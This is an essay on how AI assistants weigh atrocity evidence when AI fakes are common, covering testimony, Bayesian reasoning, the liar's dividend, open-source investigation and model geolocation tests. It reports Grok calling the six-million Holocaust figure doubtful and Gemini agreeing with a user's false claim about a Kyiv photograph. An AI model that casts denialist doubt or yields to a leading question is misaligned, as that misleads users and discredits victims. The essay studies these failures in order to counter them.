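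Paul Squire, the American consul in Geneva, complained in 1942 that reports of the Nazi killings of Jews contained horror stories left over from the First World War. That was a fair reason to doubt the claim that corpses were being made into soap, because a recycled detail is a specific warning sign, but it was not a reason to doubt the killings themselves.

### Fakes about a real massacre

The same confusion now arises within weeks. In January 2026, Iranian authorities killed thousands of people while suppressing protests. Al-Monitor's *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (2026) reported that rights groups had by then counted at least 3,428 deaths. The government had cut off the internet, and people filled the information gap with AI-generated videos, including some from the regime's supporters that purported to show huge rallies in its favour.

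A widely shared AI-generated picture showed hundreds of bodies piled in a Tehran morgue. According to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026), supporters of the regime then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, at Kahrizak. France 24's journalists confirmed the scene in the real photograph with videos of the morgue, some filmed in the same courtyard.

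In April, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator with a large following, posted a picture of people cleaning blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January killings. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* gives reasons to think AI made it. A broom merged into a hose, lines that should have met at one vanishing point did not, and the shop signs made no sense in Persian. The article also states that the crackdown killed thousands.

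Alimardani and Rigot argue that the debunked picture helped the regime present all evidence of the massacre as suspect. They cite no official who used it that way, so the morgue photograph is the better documented example. The fake was still close to real events. In their account, a woman in Tehran, whom they call Shahla, watched cleaning crews wash protesters' blood from the streets of her neighbourhood.

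People who want to discredit real evidence can also make fakes themselves. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The altered photograph then circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated, even after the investigator Tal Hagin had traced the original. This tactic works better if assistants doubt first, because one planted fake can then discredit many authentic recordings.

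### Grok's answer about the Holocaust

In May 2025, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. *The Guardian* and TechCrunch reported that Grok gave the accepted figure of about six million but said it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. Grok condemned the genocide in the same reply.

Grok's account on X later attributed the answer to a programming error on 14 May and said that an unauthorised change had made it question mainstream narratives. xAI had announced that someone altered Grok's system prompt without permission that day, but its statement was about a different scandal, in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and did not mention the Holocaust. The explanation for the Holocaust answer therefore came from the chatbot, whose explanations of its own workings are unreliable.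 Grok's published prompts include an instruction to be extremely sceptical, but outsiders cannot tell whether it contributed.

Grok's answer sounds rigorous, but it's wrong. Historians have a great deal of primary evidence, including German deportation records, the killing squads' reports to Berlin, and censuses from before and after the war. Grok identified no error in any of it. Its remark that people manipulate numbers could be made about any death toll, so it doesn't help anyone tell an inflated toll from an accurate one.

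### Doubt with a reason

The doubts that proved right in these cases started from a specific detail, such as the number of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital, a death toll that came from one telephone call, or shop signs that no Persian speaker could read. Other people could check each detail, and each would be much less likely if the claim were true.

Reflexive doubt has no such starting point and comes instead from the subject, the side the source is on, or the strangeness of the event. Kuwait's desire for a war was a sound reason to examine Nayirah's testimony closely, but it applied equally to the Kuwaitis who described real executions, so it could not distinguish true testimony from false. How often a side's material turns out to be false can reasonably affect the starting odds, but this requires actual figures. Strangeness is an even weaker guide, because real atrocities often sound like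 propaganda, as when a secret police force stole 43 bodies from a morgue and burned them in another city.

A specific sign of fakery can mislead too. Cemetery workers at Timișoara had tied wire round some bodies so that they could move them, and Delawarde took the wire as proof that opponents of the regime had staged the scene. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes a purported heatmap analysis of a photograph from Iran that someone circulated during this year's war. An assistant that repeats a sign of this kind should say who found it and whether there is an innocent explanation. It also should not treat a picture without visible flaws as proven authentic, because Wu and colleagues point out that users can now repair such flaws by asking the generator for another edit.

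An assistant that doubted well would have said that AI had probably made the Tehran streets picture, and pointed to the shop signs as evidence. It would have added that there is other evidence of the January killings, including a 1,350-page record of names that the Human Rights Activists News Agency compiled.

A rule that demands positive evidence before belief has a harder problem with people like Shahla. She took no photographs because there were too many security forces around, and guards at checkpoints were searching phones and detaining anyone who had protest footage. Other people in Iran sent out pictures of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have given them away. These pictures are hard to authenticate because they show no landmarks or faces, and the photographers left those out for fear of the people the pictures implicate.

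## The view that assistants should presume witnesses genuine

On this view, when someone says they filmed a killing or survived an attack, an assistant should provisionally believe them, and anyone who calls them a liar should give a reason. The people who photographed blood on a pavement in Shiraz could not have proved their photographs were genuine, but nobody had given a specific reason to disbelieve them.

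WITNESS, an organisation that defends video evidence of human rights abuses, has argued for this view for years. In the case of Minab, Mahsa Alimardani, one of its associate directors, and Rigot object that doubters left the victims "forced to prove that their deaths and grief were real". Calling a video fake takes seconds, but answering the accusation can require the original file, other witnesses and a forensic expert, and the people who would have to find them may be in hospital or in hiding. Researchers who work with WITNESS argue in Just Security, an online law journal, that this creates a form of "epistemic injustice" in which "those with the least power are often the least believed". They add that documenting groups have to divert money and time from other work to defend their footage.

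Disbelief can also put people in danger. According to Alimardani and Rigot, during the attacks on Iran in June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was inventing the civilian deaths because it had lied to them so often. They believed the reports only when they saw the results themselves.

### Saeed Ismail

In May 2025, Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself and asked for help. A Bluesky account called Rev. Howard Arson, with more than 20,000 followers, pointed out two words on the blanket in the photograph, "pealistic" and "spfcation". Arson thought an image generator had produced them when someone asked it for a realistic blanket. The accusations continued even after Ismail replied with more photographs and a video of the blanket, a misprinted one that his mother had bought at a local market before the war.

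Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* describes how the site confirmed that Ismail existed. He walked around his room on a video call, showed the view from the window and supplied his Palestinian ID. The fundraising site GoFundMe said it had verified his campaign. His accuser, Arson, declined to give Gizmodo a real name. Arson had taken the accusation down because he couldn't prove it, but said he was still very sceptical.

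Arson had already been wrong about another picture, which showed Sahar AlAjrami and two of her children in the rubble. Her sandals had a panda logo and the words "HAPPY LUCKY" followed by gibberish. He later found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's Facebook listing from June 2022, before image generators were widely available. In the picture, AlAjrami's son had his leg in plaster. She told Gizmodo that an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

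There were real scammers too. Molly Shah, an activist who speaks to people in Gaza every day, told Gizmodo that she had spotted fakes on Bluesky but that they were a minority. Donors therefore had good reason to check before sending money, but the existence of scammers gave them no particular reason to suspect Ismail. Brown (2025), a campaigner, reports in *1,300 Signatures, Thank You! Please keep sharing* that he had lost his Bluesky account again by mid-September.

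An assistant could not have made the video call. But if a user had asked about the photograph that May, it could have said that garbled English is common on cheap textiles, that Ismail had posted a video of the same blanket, and that it knew of no other reason to think he was invented.

### Taking someone's word

Most people know about distant wars only through what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony and disagree about whether a listener needs a reason to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out three main positions. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is a defeater, meaning a sign that the statement is false or unlikely to be true. Reductionists hold that the listener also needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony.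 Hybrid views combine elements of both, for example by requiring positive reasons from adults but not from young children.

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, was a non-reductionist. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes the tendency to believe as a rule that children follow without limit and adults learn to override. In 1992, C. A. J. Coady added an argument against reductionism. To confirm that people usually tell the truth, a listener would have to check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, and would either go in a circle or never finish. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a review of his book, explains that Coady considers testimony equal in many respects to perception and memory.

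These arguments apply to the caption on a video of a killing, which is testimony because someone is telling us that this happened here, today, and that these men did it. The footage itself is not testimony, because a camera records whatever is in front of it and a generator can produce a file with no witness at all. Reid and Coady support believing the person who wrote the caption if they were there. They offer much less support for believing an anonymous account that reposted the clip. Critics of the presumption object, with a very similar example, that it would let a reader believe a random blogger merely because the reader knows nothing against him.

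Some defenders reply that the listener must also watch for defeaters, or reasons not to believe the testimony. If an assistant has seen only a cropped screenshot, with no name, date or account history, its failure to notice any defeaters is little evidence that none exist.

Miranda Fricker's 2007 work on epistemic injustice concerns listeners who give a speaker too little credit because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Viewers do the same when they discount a video because a Palestinian, a Tigrayan or an Israeli filmed it. Such blanket judgements are common. ISD's *How the specter of AI has distracted from the reality* examined 1,200 posts that mentioned both AI and the Gaza conflict. Roughly a quarter claimed that all or most of the material from some group or viewpoint must be AI-generated, often on the basis of one example.

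Fricker's argument supports giving speakers the credit they deserve, not extra credit. It also doesn't cover every mistaken doubt. Arson's suspicion began with two odd words, and he might have said the same about a blanket in Ohio, so his doubt may not have come from prejudice.

The demand for positive reasons to trust witnesses goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles* that we trust them only because experience shows that their reports usually match the facts. He thought our trust should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few, have doubtful characters or have an interest in what they say. It should also be lower for more unusual events.

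Hume's argument about miracles does not justify disbelieving a report of an atrocity because the act is monstrous. He says that nothing counts as a miracle if it ever happens in the common course of nature. The sudden death of an apparently healthy man is unusual, but it is not a miracle, because people have often seen it happen. Soldiers have killed civilians in many wars, so experience does not count against a report of such killings as it does against a report of a resurrection. Hume also describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never seen any. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, but the reports were true. A viewer who has never lived through a war is in much the same position as the prince.

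Richard Price, an early critic of Hume, pointed out that a report of an improbable event can still be believable. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets, and a witness who misreports one draw in ten says that ticket 79 won. The report is still 90% likely to be right, because a mistaken witness could name any losing ticket and so would rarely name 79. An account of a shooting on a particular street at a particular hour resembles this report. The calculation fails if the witness has a bet on ticket 79, and so a reason to name it falsely. It also fails for a bare yes-or-no report of something very rare, because then every false alarm gives the same answer.

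### How to weigh a witness

Whichever philosopher is right, an assistant can use Bayes' rule to weigh what a witness says. For testimony, the likelihood ratio is easier to use in reverse, as how many times more likely someone is to give this account if it is true than if it is false.

How much a witness can know depends on their access to the event. A man who was in the courtyard may be able to say who fired, but probably not who gave the order. His cousin in Berlin can only repeat what he told her.

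A motive to lie weakens an account as evidence only if it makes the account more likely to be given when it is false. Bereaved parents want the killers punished, but they would want that after a real killing too, so their anger is little evidence either way. A soldier who describes what his own unit did usually has strong reasons to keep quiet, so his account deserves more weight.

Risk can also make footage more credible. Someone who carries protest footage through an Iranian checkpoint could be detained, while a fabricator could work safely from another country. This only applies if there is some sign that the person was in Iran, because someone posting anonymously can claim to be in danger when they aren't.

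Detail makes testimony more credible if other people can check it and an outsider would be unlikely to know it. Uncheckable detail used to be some evidence that an account was genuine because it took effort to invent, but a language model can now produce any amount of it. Consistency is harder to judge. Frightened people misjudge times and numbers, so honest witnesses often disagree about small things, and accounts that match word for word may have had one writer. Hume also told his readers to notice whether a witness hesitates or protests too strongly. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some research in social psychology suggests that people are not very good at recognising false testimony, and an assistant working from a transcript has less to go on because it can't hear the witness's voice.

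When several people give the same account, its strength depends mainly on whether they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a reported shooting happened are 1 to 5. A witness then gives an account that is five times more probable if the shooting happened than if it did not. The odds rise to 5 to 5, or a probability of 50%. A second witness, who was in another building and has not spoken to the first, also has a ratio of 5. Because the two are independent, their ratios multiply:

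5 × 5 = 25

The odds become 25 to 5, and the probability rises to about 83%.

If the second person is only repeating what the first one said, they would give the same account whether or not the shooting happened. Their ratio is therefore close to 1, and the probability stays at about 50%.

Often nobody knows whether the second person is copying. Suppose there is an even chance of it. Suppose also that an independent witness would give this account with a probability of 0.5 if the shooting happened and 0.1 if it did not, which is again a ratio of 5. The probability of hearing the second account is then:

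- if the shooting happened: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75
- if it did not: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55

The second ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.4, so a 50% chance of copying removes most of the second account's value.

This is a practical problem for an assistant that searches the web, because it finds pages and posts without knowing how many people their claims came from. The inflated death toll at Timișoara spread worldwide through this kind of repetition, and accusations can spread the same way. Many of the people who called Ismail fake were repeating one account's interpretation of a blanket.

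### The liar's dividend

The presumption also makes it harder for the guilty to dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend" and warned that it would grow as the public learned about deepfakes. Their article appeared in the *California Law Review* in 2019. An assistant that readily answers "probably AI" gives this benefit to any wrongdoer whose critics or supporters ask it about the evidence.

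Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented response that dismissed the story as false. The invented response either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

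The dividend was clear when people had read about the scandal. Stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are.) In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial.

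Video was much harder to deny. Two of the experiments included video, and three of their four video comparisons showed no significant gain in support. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more aware of deepfakes by then, or that the recent elections had made them more partisan. They also point out that the politician in the video condition had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying that a written story is false.

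The false denials did not always work by changing what people believed. In earlier experiments, they had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the fifth, participants were asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Falsely claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than a plain denial, so AI may add less to an old tactic than the name suggests. In one experiment, a fact check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the small gain from making it.

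A later experiment did find an effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German-speaking participants genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Participants rated the politicians' leadership ability on a seven-point scale, giving them averages of 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim and about 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

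This result contradicts the earlier one less directly than it seems to. Apologizing meant admitting the drunkenness, and no group in the experiment saw the politician stay silent. The gap may therefore reflect how much confessing hurt the politician as well as how much lying helped. Belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap.

In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said in a post that AI had made a leaked recording of him and two others. Investigations found the recording to be authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on the post. About 91% expressed distrust of his statement and only 2% accepted it. Some commenters pointed to a satellite-navigation voice in the background and two speakers talking over each other, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. Others said they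 had never trusted him.

For comparison, Mohamed also examined a March 2024 post of a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers had found that the recording was AI-generated. About 82% of the comments distrusted the post, but only a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI. The most common reason was distrust of the person who had posted it, and some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the order. These commenters seem to have judged the speaker more than the recording, though popular comments under two posts can't show what most Sudanese believed.

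None of these studies involved a massacre, or a claim of fakery made by strangers rather than by the accused. If their results apply to such cases, written testimony needs more protection from casual denial than video does, and an assistant can help by answering the denial with specific facts.

### When a government claims the presumption

Governments and armies can exploit a rule that favours witnesses. They can coach a witness, as Kuwait's supporters did with Nayirah, or pass off a fake as a leak. Mohamed describes an AI-generated recording from March 2024 in which the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, appeared to conspire with civilian politicians. Its maker had openly said it was fake, but other people and Sudan's national television later shared it as authentic. An assistant that presumed every recording genuine would have helped to spread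 it.

The presumption is easier to defend if it covers only people who say they were present, and only what they could have seen. When a ministry posts a survivor's video, the survivor may deserve to be believed about what happened to her. But the ministry was not there, and its statement about who was responsible needs the same scrutiny as a statement from any other party to a war. It is also reasonable to expect more evidence from a ministry than from a displaced man with a phone. When Gizmodo asked the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation about its video of cheering Palestinians, the foundation sent a screenshot of the metadata but not the raw file, and never made the cameraman available. This was a reason to keep asking, but it did not prove the video was fake, and Hany Farid found no signs of AI in the footage.

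In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court*, Dashti (2026) proposes a rule for courts that would also suit an assistant. Whoever offers a recording first explains where it came from and how they preserved it, and judges expect less of a displaced witness than of a prosecutor. Anyone who suspects that AI was used must then identify a problem with that particular recording, such as a platform label that conflicts with its stated origin, and can't just say that "videos can be deepfaked". The judges examine the recording more closely if the objection is specific, but they decide how much weight it deserves either way. The rule applies to both prosecution and defence.

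Russia challenged the authenticity of a photograph of one of its soldiers, Stanislav Tarasov, before the European Court of Human Rights. Investigators had used the photograph to place his unit at a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Russia objected that a tank number was missing from one of the photograph's two versions. It also cited a faint halo around Tarasov and suggested that the tanks behind him might be copies of a single vehicle. The missing number was a fair reason to look more closely, but according to Just Security, it later emerged that Tarasov had replaced his own profile picture with the version that lacked the number. The court noted this explanation in November 2022 and found that Russia's claims of "potential" fakery fell well short of establishing fabrication.

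An assistant usually can't order a party to hand over a file, as a court can, so it should tell the user exactly what it is presuming. It might say that a woman reports filming a shooting in her street on Tuesday, that it has found no specific reason to doubt her, and that nobody independent has confirmed her account yet. This treats her as honest without presenting the event as established. The wording should be the same for a Palestinian in Khan Younis and an Israeli who survived the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

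Invented witnesses remain a serious problem. Bluesky told Gizmodo that its investigations had uncovered networks in which one person ran hundreds of accounts. By the arithmetic above, each of those networks should count as one witness at most. Bluesky could investigate who controlled the accounts, but to an assistant reading the same posts, they would look like hundreds of different people.

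## The view that assistants should work as open-source investigators do

Open-source investigators establish facts from publicly available material such as posts, satellite images and maps. When they receive a video of a killing, they break the recording and its caption into small claims and check each one separately, so they don't have to start by believing or doubting whoever posted it. No single check proves a video authentic, but confidence grows as the video passes several independent checks that a fake would probably have failed. On this view, an assistant should work through the same checks as far as it can, then tell the user how far it got.

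The written standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It is meant for investigators who may have to defend their work in court. They examine the source, the file and the content, and check whether the three are consistent. They also record which steps they took, which they did not, and why.

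### The steps

Investigators usually begin by looking for the earliest copy. A copy from before the alleged event disproves the caption's date. Finding no older copy proves much less, because people may have shared the file in private messages first. OHCHR therefore prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online".

Next they look at the uploader, including any links to a party in the conflict. Someone who claims to be filming in a besieged town should have other posts consistent with being there. These checks can expose an impostor, but an uploader with an honest history may still have been fooled by someone else's clip. An anonymous upload doesn't count against a recording. The protocol says that a missing author is generally not critical, because the material can be authenticated in other ways.

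The next step is geolocation. A close match on several unusual features, such as a ridge, a road junction or a minaret, rules out nearly every other place on earth. But the scene could still be from a different year than claimed, and someone could have altered part of the frame.

Open-source investigators use shadows, weather and construction to work out when a recording was made, a process called chronolocation. If a video shows a clear sky, a report of heavy rain all day rules out that date, but a report of clear weather does little to confirm it because clear days are common. Buildings are often more useful, because a wall built in March cannot appear in a video from that January.

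Investigators then look for other recordings of the same event and for satellite images from before and after it. A second video from another street is strong support if a different person filmed it. Satellite images can show that a crater or a row of graves appeared between two dates, but a shooting may leave nothing visible from space.

Satellite images aren't always available when people need them. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that free images of those areas from Europe's Sentinel satellites appeared 24 hours late. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, complains in Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that commercial restrictions on images of the Middle East have significantly delayed verification. The images can also be false. The Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, posted an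 AI-generated satellite picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar that got almost a million views. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings underneath.

Witnesses can explain what happened before the camera started and who the people in the frame were. They also know local details that outsiders miss, such as which months a track is passable. Their accounts need the same checks as any other testimony, including whether the witness was in a position to know and whether the account is independent.

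The last step is to preserve the file, though it often has to come early. Platforms tend to delete graphic footage, so OHCHR tells investigators to save the best available version at once if removal is likely, and to keep verifying afterwards. They save the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. They also compute a hash value, a string of characters derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since they saved it, but not whether anyone altered it before then.

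### The killings at Zelevet

In July 2018, a video spread on social media showing soldiers leading away two women and two young children, blindfolding them, forcing them to the ground and shooting them. The soldiers accuse the women of involvement with Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group. Cameroon's government dismissed the video as "fake news". BBC Africa Eye, an investigative unit, examined it in the film *Anatomy of a Killing*. In *Cameroon atrocity*, the BBC's page for the film, Leroy and Strick promise proof of where and when the killings happened and who was responsible.

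The investigators started with a mountain ridge in the opening seconds of the video. They spent hours trying and failing to match its outline to the terrain of northern Cameroon. Then a Cameroonian source suggested the area around Zelevet, a town near the Nigerian border, and the outline matched. Buildings, tracks and trees in the video also matched satellite images of a dirt road outside the town. The tip saved a great deal of searching, but nobody had to trust the source, because anyone could check the match.

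Satellite images then narrowed the date. One structure in the video had not been built by November 2014, and another was gone by February 2016. A footpath in the video was visible from above only in the hot, dry months from January to April.

Shadows narrowed it further. The length of a person's shadow gives the sun's height in the sky, and its direction gives the sun's bearing. If the latitude is known, those two angles determine the sun's declination, which is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead on that day:

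sin(declination) = sin(latitude) × sin(height) + cos(latitude) × cos(height) × cos(bearing)

Suppose, with invented measurements, that a soldier 1.75 metres tall casts a one-metre shadow and that the sun's bearing is 104°, a little south of east. The shadow's length puts the sun about 60° above the horizon. At Zelevet, about 11° north of the equator, the formula gives a declination of about 2.7° north, which occurs around 27 March and again around 16 September. The dry-season footpath rules out September. A three-degree error in the bearing would shift the date by three or four days, so the result should be given as a range. The Intercept (2018) reported that the BBC's range was 20 March to 5 April 2015.

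To establish who fired, the investigators identified one rifle as a Zastava M21, a Serbian model that is uncommon in the region but used by some Cameroonian units. The government had argued that its soldiers in the north wore pale desert camouflage, not the darker pattern seen in the video, but photographs showed soldiers in the area wearing the darker pattern. To name the men, the team used nicknames spoken in the video, social media profiles and information from a former soldier. It also relied on outside specialists. Daniel Adamson, one of the film's producers, told Poynter that some people in the open-source community are great at analysing weapons and others at geolocation.

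These findings vary in strength. The ridge and the satellite images almost ruled out another country as the location. The rifle and uniforms were weaker evidence of who the men were, since an armed group can capture both. The names depended partly on testimony. But a legal process independent of the BBC also implicated the same army. According to the BBC's *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, the government later arrested seven soldiers, and four were sentenced to ten years in prison. The BBC had identified three of the shooters.

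If someone had asked an assistant about the video in mid-July 2018, the assistant could have cited more than the official denial. On 12 July, Amnesty International published its own analysis of the weapons, uniforms and speech in the video, and said there was credible evidence that Cameroonian soldiers were responsible. The assistant could also have pointed out that the ridge was distinctive enough to check.

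### El Fasher from above

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, from Sudan's army on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months. Phone and internet connections had largely failed and outside journalists could not get in, so much of the information that reporters would normally gather had to come from satellite images.

Within days, the Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health published an analysis of satellite images taken before and after the city fell. The later images showed clusters of objects about the size of human bodies, some of them near reddish patches of ground and near vehicles that the lab attributed to the RSF. In December, the lab reported about 150 such clusters. Many had shrunk or disappeared by late November, and the lab interpreted this as a sign that bodies had been removed.

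The comparison over time made these images persuasive. A dark shape in a single image might be luggage or a dead animal, but dozens of new shapes in the days when people were reporting massacres are much harder to explain innocently. The lab still described the objects only as "consistent with" bodies, because the images could not show a face, a wound or the person who fired. The images also could not distinguish civilians from fighters or give a reliable death toll.

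Other evidence filled some of those gaps. RSF fighters filmed themselves shooting captives, and survivors who reached the town of Tawila described killings on the road. The World Health Organization relayed reports that more than 460 patients and their companions had been killed at the city's Saudi Maternity Hospital, which the RSF denied. An assistant asked about one of the fighters' videos could cite the satellite findings as evidence of mass killings, but it would still need to establish where the video was filmed before saying that it came from El Fasher.

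### How well models find places

Researchers have tested language models more on geolocation than on any other step. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints results from the investigative group Bellingcat. In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests with 25 of its own holiday photographs from every continent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, and Google Lens, an ordinary image-search tool, beat most of the other models.

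Two months later, Bellingcat gave 24 models 20 of the photographs and scored each answer from 0 to 10. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, so a newer model is not always better at this task. Only AI Mode recognised a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models had named the right country but missed the town, with many choosing Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while GPT-5's stronger versions chose France.

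By autumn 2026, the best models had become much better at geolocating photographs. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each model 52 harder photographs that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half the photographs within 25 kilometres, and several placed at least ten within one kilometre. None came close to finding the exact spot consistently.

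Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how accurately models could locate 6,000 Flickr photographs without search or other tools. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and 23.7% of its answers were within one kilometre of the right place. Opus 5's median error was 181 kilometres, and 18.0% of its answers were within one kilometre. Anthropic compared these results with a median error of 151 kilometres for the top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people locate Street View scenes. The comparison is rough because the players saw different images and could move around in them.

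These results are more useful for checking some captions than others. An error of 25 kilometres hardly matters if the caption names the wrong country, as chatbots did when they placed the Minab cemetery in Turkey and Indonesia. Confirming that soldiers shot four people on a particular road outside Zelevet requires a location accurate to within metres, so a model's guess only gives investigators a place to start comparing satellite images. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, whom Willison quotes, compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, which makes the job faster, though someone still has to check the result.

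Accuracy in war zones may also be lower than the averages. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a test of ten models, found that they tended to do better in places such as North America and Western Europe than in underrepresented regions. Their success depended heavily on urban scenes, street-level views and recognisable landmarks. A village in Darfur has few of these, and bombing may have destroyed any landmarks it had.

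Writing visible in a photograph can help chatbots identify where it was taken, but it can also mislead them. CJR found that most of the chatbots it tested could read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact location. But when researchers from WITNESS added an Arabic street sign and military uniforms to a photograph of the 2024 floods in Spain, Gemini confidently placed it in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) measures this weakness by testing 20 models on five versions of each scene: the original, one with its text removed, and three with compatible, unrelated or misleading text.

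### When a forger can copy the landmarks

The Spanish flood experiment comes from the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, in which Georgia Edwards, Zuzanna Wojciak and shirin anlen of WITNESS raise a serious objection to the whole approach. Investigators have long assumed that footage is more likely to be real if they can identify where it was filmed, but that assumption gets weaker as AI generators get better at imitating real streets, shadows and skylines.

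Their main example is a video that Iranian state media circulated in June 2025, showing an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran's Tajrish district. Some fact-checkers and forensic experts declared it genuine, and one investigator worked out the coordinates of both explosions. Other experts, using AI-detection tools, noticed blurring in parts of the frame and odd movements by motorcycles and pedestrians, and thought someone might have altered the video with AI. The dispute over the video is unresolved, although nobody denies that the strikes happened.

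The authors accept that video models still struggle to reproduce a real place well enough to survive close scrutiny, but they expect this to change. Tampering with part of a real video is already easy.

By Bayes' rule, a match between a video and the place in its caption is weaker evidence of authenticity when more fakes also match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of authentic videos match but only 5% of fakes do. A match is then 18 times as probable if the video is authentic. If better generators raise the share of fakes that match to 45%, a match is only twice as probable. And if a forger has added bodies to a real video of a real street, the background will still match, so the match is no evidence about the bodies.

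Investigators can reply by giving more weight to evidence the forger does not control. A forger can use a generator to copy a ridge near Zelevet, but cannot insert a missing wall into several companies' satellite archives or get a stranger to film the same explosion from another street. Saving clips early also helps with authentication, because someone who makes a fake after satellite images come out can copy the damage they show. If an investigator saved a clip before those images existed, and they later confirm its unusual details, fabrication becomes much less likely.

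This reply works less well when the event is real and widely reported, because a forger can build a fake from true details. Corroboration will then confirm that the event happened without settling whether the recording is authentic. In the Tajrish case, an assistant should say that the strikes are well documented and that experts disagree about whether this video is an unaltered recording of them.

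Edwards, Wojciak and anlen also recommend that investigators document every step so that others can repeat it, and that people who know the local language and politics lead the work. They want AI to supplement investigators, not replace them, because AI tools made mistakes in their own experiments. ChatGPT suggested two real border crossings as the location of an entirely AI-generated "Gaza border" video. They also used AI to restore the building in a picture of a burnt-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, and added a timestamp from three months after the fire. Gemini described the shadows and street activity as consistent with the timestamp, and mentioned the fire only when they asked whether the building still looked like that.

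The wording of a question had a similar effect. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but it agreed when the researchers said they had read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation. A developer could reduce this problem by having the assistant estimate the location before it sees the caption, then compare its estimate with the caption.

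### What an assistant can do, and what it should report

The division of labour below assumes an assistant that can search by image, open web pages and run calculations. Many assistants lack at least one of these tools.

| Step | An assistant can | A person still needs to |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest copy | Search for matching images and give the oldest date found | Ask people in private groups where the file came from |
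| Uploader | Read public posts and point out contradictions | Contact the uploader and ask for the original file |
| Place | Suggest locations and list the features to compare | Confirm a match that matters, feature by feature |
| Date | Look up weather and calculate the sun's position | Check the shadow measurements and unclear building work |
| Other views | Find other recordings and compare available satellite images | Buy or request recent high-resolution images |
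| Witnesses | Collect published accounts and trace shared origins | Interview witnesses and protect them |
| Preservation | Explain what to save and calculate a hash | Keep the original and record who has handled it |

The table will soon be out of date. Postma and Ramalho report promising early results from tools that Bellingcat is building to help AI agents geolocate images. People will probably be needed to interview frightened witnesses for longer than they are needed to measure shadows.

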